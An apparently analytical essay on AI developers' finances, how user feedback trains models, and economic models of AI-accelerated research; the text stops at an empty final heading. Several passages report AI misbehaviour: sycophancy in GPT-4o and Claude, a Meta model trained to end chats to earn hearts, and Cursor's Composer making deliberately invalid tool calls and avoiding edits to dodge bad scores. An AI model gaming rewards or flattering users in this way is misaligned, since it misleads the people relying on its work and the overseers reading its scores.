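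The figures in Anthropic's column come from the company's own prospectus, and anyone who signs a false prospectus risks a lawsuit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* gives the annual figures, which auditors have to check before a company can list in the United States. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the quarterly figures are unaudited. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, took OpenAI's annual figures from leaked audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified independently. The evidence is weakest for OpenAI's 2026 quarters, which rely on press accounts of an investor presentation, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The second-quarter revenue is inferred from reported growth of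 about 50%.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that OpenAI books only its own share of such sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these clouds. In the first half of 2026, all of its sales and marketing costs, including the cloud companies' share, equalled a fifth of revenue. Subtracting a fifth from its third-quarter revenue leaves $13.6 billion, so Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI by either method.

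Run rates can be much higher than booked revenue. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. According to You and Bye, its run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, which was double its booked revenue for the year because sales had grown so quickly. Its reported run rate at the end of July 2026 was $65 billion. Annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, which suggests that growth was much slower after July.

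OpenAI's run rate is harder to establish. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* reports that the company put it at about $50 billion in October, roughly $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Booked revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is equivalent to $40 billion a year. A fast-growing company could well have a run rate of $50 billion by the end of that quarter, but a figure of $70 billion would require a different way of counting.

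Forecasts have sometimes been too low. OpenAI's 2025 revenue beat the company's own target, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

### Where a dollar of Anthropic's revenue goes

Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and had operating costs of $16.98 billion. For each dollar of revenue, it spent about $1.04:

| Cost | Billions of dollars | Cents per dollar of revenue | Basis |
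|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 | 14.6 | prospectus |
| Cloud partners' share, sales and marketing | 3.2 | 19.6 | prospectus |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least 5.93 | 36.4 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Researchers, data and other research costs | at most 3.8 | 23.4 | estimate, explained below |
| Administration and other costs | 1.7 | 10.2 | estimate, by subtraction |

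Serving, partners and marketing took 34 cents of each dollar of revenue, which left 66 cents. A year earlier, they had left only 2 cents. Most of the 19.6 cents spent on sales probably went to the cloud companies. A reader who commented on OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* found that partner fees had risen by $2.7 billion.

The estimate for researchers and data is based on a calculation by OnlyCFO, a newsletter on company finance. If Anthropic counted half of its research and development spending as a cost of sales, its gross margin would drop from 85% to 55.5%. Half of that spending therefore equals about 30% of revenue, and all of it equals about 60%, or $9.7 billion. Subtracting the estimated spending on compute leaves $3.8 billion for researchers and data.

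No published figures separate spending on researchers' pay from spending on data. The $1 billion a year that Anthropic had discussed spending on RL environments would be about 3 cents of each dollar of revenue. If final training runs take 10% of Anthropic's research compute, as was estimated for OpenAI in 2024, they account for less than 4 of the 36 cents that go to research compute.

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash during those six months, even though it made an operating loss. One reason is that it paid employees $2.2 billion in shares, which count as a cost but use no cash. Another is that it earned more than $1 billion in interest on its savings, according to *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch). Most of those savings came from investors, so customers provided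 less than the full $3.9 billion.

OpenAI's revenue did not pay for any research in 2025. For each dollar it earned, the company spent 57 cents on serving its models and 44 cents on sales and marketing, which together slightly exceeded its revenue. It spent another $1.47 on research. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, and OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026 to earn money from the rest. In August it said that advertising was heading for $1 billion a year, about a tenth of what the company now earns in a quarter.

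Smaller developers devote a similar or larger share of their spending to research compute. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of Anthropic and of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that published accounts when they listed in January 2026:

| Company and period | Research compute | Serving | Staff | Other | Revenue as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% (with other) | – | 46% |
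| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% | 17% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% | 9% |

Epoch AI had to rely on press reports for Anthropic's spending. The reports put compute at $6.8 billion, close to the $7.33 billion in the prospectus, but they put total expenses at only $9.7 billion, compared with $12.65 billion in the prospectus. The missing costs include the $1.5 billion book settlement.

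### Customers and experiments compete for chips

Serving customers also takes chips away from research. According to its prospectus, Anthropic manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Customers want more compute than it has, so Anthropic could have used every chip it keeps for research to earn money instead.

In the first half of 2026, each dollar Anthropic spent on serving brought in about $5.50 after sales and partner costs. If it had used a tenth of its research compute to serve customers at the average price, it would have earned roughly $3 billion more. This is an upper estimate, because the customers it could not serve would probably have paid less than average, but the incentive to move compute from research to serving is still considerable.

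The shortage may get worse. In a commentary summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity and uses 30 for customers and 70 for research. A year later it has 350 units, and customers want 300. If it meets all of that demand, research falls to 50 units. If it still gives customers 30% of its capacity, research rises to 245 units, but customers get only about a third of what they want.

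Anthropic's accounts look more like the second case. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on serving rose 2.3-fold and its research compute about fivefold, while revenue rose 14-fold. Serving's share of its compute fell from 44% to at most 27%. Research gained more compute than serving did over the year, though growing demand may have interrupted experiments for days or weeks at a time, which half-yearly totals would not show.

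Customers faced limits instead. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In September, OpenAI closed its most expensive ChatGPT plan to new subscribers. More efficient software also let developers serve more people with each chip.

A developer can also rent extra chips at short notice, but it pays more for them. Short-term rentals made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, and revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to Sacra. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of the expensive compute went to customers and how much to research. Either way, a dollar of revenue bought less research than it would have at long-term prices. The company expects to replace these rentals with cheaper capacity as its own data centres open, so the extra expense should be temporary.

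### What erodes the surplus

The price of a given level of capability keeps falling. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, does a task for about 40% less than Opus 5, and that the company preserved its margins because the new model is also more efficient. But the same percentage margin on a lower price brings in less money per task. If the price and the cost of serving both fall by 40%, the developer has to sell 67% more tasks to earn the same surplus.

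So far, customers have bought enough extra to make up for lower prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Competitors are cutting prices too. In October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine office tasks, at half the price of two others in its range.

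Open-weight models also limit prices. Anyone can download one and run it, so cloud companies compete to offer it for little more than the cost of the chips. Once an open-weight model can process invoices as well as Claude, Anthropic can't charge much extra for that work. If open-weight developers need six months to match a new model, its owner has about six months to charge a premium for what only that model can do.

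Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, but the six leading ones together make only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Their revenue understates the threat to Anthropic, because a free model can take sales from Anthropic without earning its developer anything. Some of Anthropic's customers may also be helping its rivals catch up. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and OnlyCFO believes that most of these customers were using Claude's answers to train competing models.

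Developers therefore have to replace their models quickly. Model versions less than six months old produced over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A conventional software company can sell a program for years after writing it, but much of Anthropic's research may be closer to a running cost, needed to keep the revenue it already has. That is why OnlyCFO counted half of research as a cost of sales, although it calls this share arbitrary. The true share could be lower, since some new versions are probably inexpensive updates of older models.

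### How a model can pay for itself while the company loses money

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion in the following year, after serving and sales costs. During that year, the company spends $4 billion on the next model, so it loses $2 billion. The second model then earns $8 billion, but the third costs $16 billion, and the loss grows to $8 billion. Each model earns twice what it cost to develop, so the third would earn $32 billion. If the company then spent only $16 billion on the fourth model, it would make a profit of $16 billion.

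In general, if the last model cost C, earned m × C, and was followed by a model costing g × C, the company's result is:

result = (m − g) × C

An AI company loses money whenever its research spending grows by a larger factor than each model returns on its cost. The company is choosing these losses if it could slow its spending without losing customers to a better model.

Anthropic's figures roughly fit this description. Its research costs rose from about $2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so g was about 5. In the first half of 2026 it had $10.7 billion left after serving and sales costs, a little over five times its research costs a year earlier, so m was only slightly larger than g. That left a small surplus after research, which administrative costs turned into a loss. This calculation assumes that research produces revenue a year later, but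 Anthropic's newest models started earning much sooner.

OpenAI's models had not repaid their development by the same measure. In 2025 the company had $5.6 billion left after serving costs, less than the $7.8 billion it had spent on research in 2024, and marketing costs used up the $5.6 billion. An OpenAI model could still have earned back the cost of its final training run. But the company also has to pay for failed experiments and for methods that several models share, so repaying that run alone doesn't show that sales can finance research.

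### Cash and persuasion

Revenue pays for research directly and makes investors and suppliers more willing to fund it. Anthropic's revenue from 2023 to 2025 equalled 30% of its operating costs, and OpenAI's in 2024 and 2025 equalled 36%.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since diverged. Anthropic's revenue covered 96% of its operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, while OpenAI's covered about 48% in the third quarter. Customers therefore pay for nearly all of Anthropic's current research, but OpenAI still needs outside money for about half of its operating costs.

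Anthropic has spent very little of the money it has raised, as Zvi observes. The unspent money still helps it obtain chips, because it reassures the suppliers who must build capacity in advance. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in nine months, so suppliers are relying mainly on its savings and continued growth.

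Investors also change a company's valuation by much more than the revenue they are reacting to. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The $500 billion cut was about 75 times the cash its operations produced that year. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* reports that OpenAI raised the first $11 billion of its latest funding at a lower valuation than it had wanted, though investors still value it at more than $1 trillion.

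On balance, revenue has so far supported research more by attracting investors than by paying for the work directly. Outside money paid for most research at both companies until 2026, and most of the capacity they have ordered depends on expected revenue. However, some of the outside money was a bet on the technology. Anthropic spent almost $600 million in 2023 and earned only $41 million, so its sales can't have been what convinced its early backers.

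As cash from customers becomes more important, Anthropic's research will depend more on those customers' budgets. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract, so they could cut their spending at any time.

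## What usage supplies besides money

Customers also leave a record of how well a model worked. When a programmer deletes code that a model has just written, the model's developer learns that it failed on a real task, which no demonstration the developer paid for would have revealed. If such records improve models, a company with more users will have better models, which will attract still more users. The company could then pull ahead of its rivals even without earning more per customer.

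### What users reveal

A deployed model can give its developer several kinds of information:

- ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a heart;
- corrections, as when a user replies that she meant last year's figures;
- choices, such as accepting or rejecting a suggested line of code;
- records of long tasks, including the files an agent opened, the commands it ran and whether anyone kept the result;
- failures that nobody at the company had thought to test for.

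Users rarely give ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to about 0.1% of its messages. Choices are far more plentiful because people make them in the course of their work.

Knowing where a model fails is useful even if the developer never trains on the conversations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 study in which Anthropic checked conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic (it told people what they wanted to hear) in 9% of them overall but in 38% of those about spirituality. A developer who knows this can commission training data for that weakness. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta did something similar for the AI characters on its social networks, which often answered in English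 when users wrote in Hindi. Meta built training data from failures in live conversations and cut the error rate on a set of hard cases from 75% to 1.5%.

### From a keystroke to an update

Cursor, a code editor with its own AI models, has published one of the clearest accounts of training on users' choices. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Training then works like this:

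1. The model reads the code around the cursor and either makes a suggestion or shows nothing. Its choices are partly random, so it tries different options.
2. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab, or rejects it.
3. A program turns the response into a reward of 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 if the model showed nothing.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded choices more likely and penalised ones less likely.
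5. Cursor releases the new version and collects new responses to it.

The adjustment in the fourth step, averaged over many suggestions, is:

Δθ = α × r × ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size and r for the reward. Moving the parameters in the direction given by the last term makes choice a more likely in situation s. If users would accept a suggestion 40% of the time, showing it earns 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on average, which is better than showing nothing. At a 10% chance of acceptance the average is −0.15, so the model learns to show nothing.

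The formula is valid only for choices made by the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Most of the improvement may have come from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

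### Results from live products

Cursor does the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into a new version in about five hours. Cursor tests each new version before release to check that it hasn't become worse at something else. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest. Composer still gets most of its training in simulated environments, and live use mainly supplies the person giving the instructions, who is the hardest part to simulate.

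Meta went through 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters. Seven of the eight it released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Training on fresh prompts, from the latest version's conversations, raised that measure 10.6% more than training on prompts from earlier versions.

Google tuned a version of Gemini for its own engineers. According to *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), engineers using it submitted 11–14% more code changes made with the coding agent than colleagues using the ordinary model. This shows that engineers made more use of the agent, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could solve harder problems.

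It is also hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from user data. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes five rounds of development in which the team changed the data, the training method and the tests. The team also made 113 sets of changes to the editor software. A rise in accepted suggestions could come from any of these changes.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

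Han and colleagues trained a program to predict which messages would get a Love reaction, then rewarded Meta's model for scoring well on it. They kept the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety and varied only the weight on Love:

| Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
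| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart ("Love") at the end of a friendly chat, so training on this signal taught the model to end chats. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one that gave Love more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, for example to a user who was typing gibberish.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Along with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

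OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and thought several of the changes had contributed, so ratings may not have been the main cause. But it had used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, and a trial that measured whether users liked the model was unlikely to reveal that it had become too agreeable.

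Approval is an even worse guide to quality on hard tasks, because users often can't tell whether an answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 tax questions confidently and gets 60 right. If users notice only 10 of the 40 errors, they approve of 90 answers. A more honest version admits that it is unsure about those 40 questions, and users approve of only half of those replies, for a total of 80 approvals. Training on approval would therefore favour the version that misled 30 people.

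The published evidence fits this. The program that Han and colleagues trained to predict Love reactions was poor at telling true answers from false ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) trained models on the feedback implicit in users' follow-up messages, which helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Nie and colleagues noticed that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to stop asking them. One version of their model did badly because training had pushed it too far towards predicted user preferences. They then relied mainly on trained annotators and used predictions of user behaviour only to help choose training examples.

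A lack of reaction from users is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user copies an answer only if she both likes it and has a reason to copy it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are good, and users copy 60 of those and none of the others. A program that counted every uncopied answer as bad would be wrong about 540 of the 940.

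Checking later whether people kept the work gives a better signal, but a model can learn to exploit that too. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems and argues that real users expose such tricks sooner than a simulated test would, because they want their work done. That is plausible for failures that users notice.

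### Whose data a developer may use

The highest-paying customers often provide no training data. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking individual users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans. It excludes business, government and education customers, and anyone who uses Claude through the API (the interface for other companies' software), including through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, so the change excludes at least that much of its business.

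Under the new terms, Anthropic also trains on chats unless users turn the setting off, whereas previously it did so only if they turned the setting on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

Privacy law sets further limits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and in many cases lets people object or demand deletion. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation in future training, but a company can't easily remove what an existing model has learned from that conversation.

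Developers also forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. Cursor, for example, offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own model, Composer, but it can't freely train Composer on their output. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from customers who break its rules suggests that such bans are hard to enforce.

Free users supply plenty of conversations but little revenue, the opposite of business customers. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. In *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), companies give apps away in exchange for the usable data that each transaction produces. Individual programmers on paid plans may offer a developer of AI agents the best mix of revenue and data. Their coding sessions are records of long, skilled tasks, which the developer can use if the programmers agree.

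A developer can also let an agent learn from a business without training the shared model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that products mostly store lessons from use as notes, skills and tools, because people can inspect and undo them. This improves the company's own agent but not other customers' agents.

### A model in which work trains its replacement

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model what happens if ordinary work keeps producing training data. People or machines can do each task i, and its output is:

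yᵢ = ψ × lᵢ + fᵢ × Dᵢ^η × kᵢ

Here lᵢ is labour and ψ is its productivity, kᵢ is the capital (such as computers running AI) that does the task, and fᵢ sets how useful data is for the task. Dᵢ is the accumulated data about the task, which grows with every unit of output, whether a person or a machine produces it. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so data has diminishing returns. With η = 0.5, machines need a hundred times the data to become ten times as productive. If output stays constant, increasing the data a hundredfold takes 99 times as long as doubling it.

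Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily the economy can replace one task's output with another's. If σ is at most 1/η, which is 2 in this example, machines eventually do every task. The economy still needs the tasks that AI does badly, so people keep doing them, and their work produces the missing data. If σ is higher, production shifts towards tasks that machines already do cheaply. Data then accumulates mainly on those tasks, and people may keep some of the others permanently. In either case, full automation follows if data from each task helps with related ones and these links eventually connect the whole economy.

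In the model, the last tasks take a long time to automate if the stock of machines is fixed, because the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. If that share fell in inverse proportion to time and reached 10% after ten years, it would reach 1% after 100 years. If the economy can instead use its growing output to build more machines, growth becomes explosive.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia assume that all work leaves usable data, but contracts and privacy settings prevent this for many of the most valuable tasks. Cunningham and colleagues similarly assume that data accumulates one-for-one with economic output. Farboodi, Koh and Xia also assume that data never loses its value, whereas it depreciates in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model. Meta's experience suggests that conversation data, at least, does lose value. A program trained on people's preferences up to September 2024 agreed with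 new judgements from September 72.5% of the time, but with those from October only 57.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

In the model, data also belongs to the whole economy, so the model gives a reason to expect that use will increase automation, but not that the company with the most users will lead.

### Whether more users mean better models

Cursor is the best example of usage helping to improve a model. The company started from an openly available model, trained it further and then specialised it around real usage, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their lower reasoning settings in tests by Artificial Analysis. It cost $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. GPT-5.5 did better at its highest setting, though.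 The live A/B gains for the earlier Composer 1.5 were also only 2–3%, so most of Composer's strength probably came from something other than usage.

At the frontier, the company with the most users has no clear lead in capability. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, yet a Claude model topped the Epoch Capabilities Index in early September 2026. Meta can offer a chatbot to Instagram's and WhatsApp's users, but its models don't lead the index. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model before its chatbot was widely used. Optimising for conversation can also reduce other abilities. Meta's character model scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems shortly before its public launch, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on.

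A developer may not need a huge number of users to collect enough feedback. Han and colleagues used about 100,000 Love reactions. If 0.1% of messages get one, collecting that many takes 100 million messages. A chatbot with a million users who each get ten replies a day would produce those messages in ten days. More users help most with rare problems. A one-in-a-million failure would occur 400 times a day at Tab's volume, but only once a day in a product with a million daily requests.

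On this evidence, usage data makes products better suited to their users but has not produced a measurable lead in general capability. A correlation between users and capability would not show that usage data improves capability, because good models attract users, and users also bring in money for chips. A developer could test for an effect by training copies of one model on a tenth, half and all of its usage records, with the same compute, and having experts grade the copies on difficult work. Records of long tasks are the most likely to improve the results, because they show how a job unfolds over hours and whether the customer kept the result.

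## The loop from capability to revenue and back

Customers' payments probably matter more for developing the next model than their usage records do. A better model can then earn more money and help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues model how these effects combine and when they would produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if no input from outside the loop grows.

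Full automation of AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because automated researchers could still run out of easy ideas or have to wait for chips. Even if progress did accelerate, it might not become an explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

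### AI that improves algorithms

In the idea-production equation, the exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If a company's staff and chips never grow, percentage growth in its algorithmic efficiency slows whenever φ is below 1. For example, if φ is 0.4, raising efficiency by 10% makes each year's improvement only about 4% larger.

Now suppose AI helps with the research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which finds further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. If the elasticities along it multiply to 0.5, the same 10% gain in efficiency makes each year's improvement 4% larger directly and 5% larger through better AI. The total of 9% is still less than 10%, so growth still slows. If the product is 0.7, the total is 11% and growth speeds up. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

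φ + strength of the core loop > 1

Even then, acceleration may not last, because the elasticities can fall as people, chips or data become scarce. An apparent takeoff would then turn out to be a temporary period of faster growth.

### Adding money

In the full version of the model, more capable AI also raises output, Y. This can mean a country's national output or a single company's revenue. Output then pays for more data and for three kinds of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more output buys 1% more new compute and data. Progress accelerates if three loops add up to more than 1:

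Core loop: ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) ÷ (1 − φ)

\+ Training loop: ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]

\+ Research-spending loop: ε(C,A) × ε(Y,C) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] ÷ (1 − φ)

\> 1

Here ε(Y,C) means the elasticity of Y with respect to C, and likewise for the other pairs. The terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε(Ȧ,C) | how much faster algorithms improve when AI is 1% more capable |
| ε(C,A) | how much capability rises with 1% more algorithmic efficiency |
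| ε(C,T) | how much capability rises with 1% more training compute |
| ε(C,D) | how much capability rises with 1% more data |
| ε(Y,C) | how much output, or a developer's budget, rises when AI is 1% more capable |
| ε(Ȧ,E) | how much faster algorithms improve with 1% more experimental compute |
| ε(Ȧ,K) | how much faster algorithms improve with 1% more compute for running AI researchers |
| φ | how much faster algorithms improve with 1% more algorithmic efficiency |

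In the training loop, better AI earns money that pays for larger training runs and more data, which make the next model better. This loop could work even without better algorithms. In the research-spending loop, the money pays for AI researchers and experiments that improve the algorithms. If better AI earned nothing, ε(Y,C) would be zero and only the core loop would remain.

Because the three are added together, progress can accelerate even if each loop is too weak on its own.

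### The estimate without revenue

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers only on the core loop, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They rewrite its strength as a product of three factors:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log efficiency

They assume the return to research is 1 and use the ECI's slope of 6.5 for the last factor. The product then exceeds 1 if the remaining factor is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research about 15% more productive.

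They estimate the actual effect at 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point.

At 9% per point, the strength of the core loop is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. A loop this weak cannot sustain acceleration, but it still amplifies progress from other sources. If human researchers raise efficiency by 1%, better AI eventually adds another 0.59%, that gain adds 0.35%, and so on, toward a total of about 2.4%.

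### How far to trust 15% and 9%

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It is based on people's estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The survey was about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are measured up to Opus 4.8, so the two figures may not describe the same model. The calculation also assumes that research as a whole gains as much as researchers' productivity does. If labour is a third of research costs and σ is 1, a fourfold gain for researchers becomes a 1.6-fold gain for research, or 3% per point, and the core loop's strength drops to 0.19.

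But an average over 16 points may understate what each point is worth now. More recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If such a doubling came from fewer than about 4.5 ECI points, each point would be worth more than 15%. That would still be a gain in labour alone, and the evidence for it would be informal polls and interviews.

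The 15% threshold is no more certain. Epoch AI's tenfold figure for efficiency implies a return to research of 2.1, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. An effect of 9% would then be enough, so one disputed number can reverse the conclusion. The slope of 6.5 is uncertain too. It measures the effect of more compute, and algorithms that help mainly in large training runs would do less if those runs stopped growing.

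Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the 9% without surveys. They treat the AI workforce as C^γ × K, where K is the compute that runs AI researchers and γ measures how much the quality of those researchers matters compared with their number. A 2023 study implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more ECI point would have the same effect as adding 16–35% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort is γ multiplied by K's share of research spending. Nobody outside the companies knows that share, but if it were 20%, each point would add only 3–6%. Even with γ at 0.3, the share would have to be about half for the effect to reach 15%. The 2023 study is old, though, and γ may have risen since models became able to work for hours alone.

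In an experiment cited in the paper, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Running more agents would therefore not have replaced the people, at least on this task.

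### How much revenue would close the gap

Cunningham and colleagues leave the version with revenue for future work, so the following is a rough calculation with their formula, not their estimate. It keeps their values for the core loop and makes two more assumptions:

- more data has no effect on capability, so ε(C,D) is 0;
- compute makes up 60% of research spending, close to the share implied by Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026.

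Let y be the proportional increase in a developer's budget per ECI point. The loops then have these strengths:

| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.09 × 6.5 | 0.59 |
| Training | 6.5 × y | 6.5y |
| Research spending | 6.5 × 0.6 × y | 3.9y |
| Total | | 0.59 + 10.4y |

The total passes 1 when y is about 0.04. If each ECI point raised the developer's budget by 4%, the extra money would make up the difference between 1 and the contribution from AI's own research.

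The answer changes with the strength of the core loop:

| Assumption about the core loop | Core strength | Budget increase needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are four times as productive, and research gains as much | 0.59 | 4% |
| Staff are only twice as productive | 0.28 | 7% |
| Fourfold gain in labour, with labour a third of research | 0.19 | 8% |
| AI adds nothing to research | 0 | 10% |
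| Return to research is 2.1 instead of 1 | 1.23 | none |

Revenue has grown much faster than any of these requirements. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue rose tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about 15% per point on the formula's logarithmic scale. At y = 0.15, the total would be 2.2, more than twice the threshold. Revenue at most other developers has grown about threefold a year, or 8% per point if the index gains 14 points a year.

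A tenfold increase in training compute also corresponds to a gain of about 15 points, so revenue has risen roughly in proportion to effective compute. If every extra dollar of revenue were spent on training compute at a constant price, the training loop alone would have a strength very close to 1.

### Why observed growth overstates the effect

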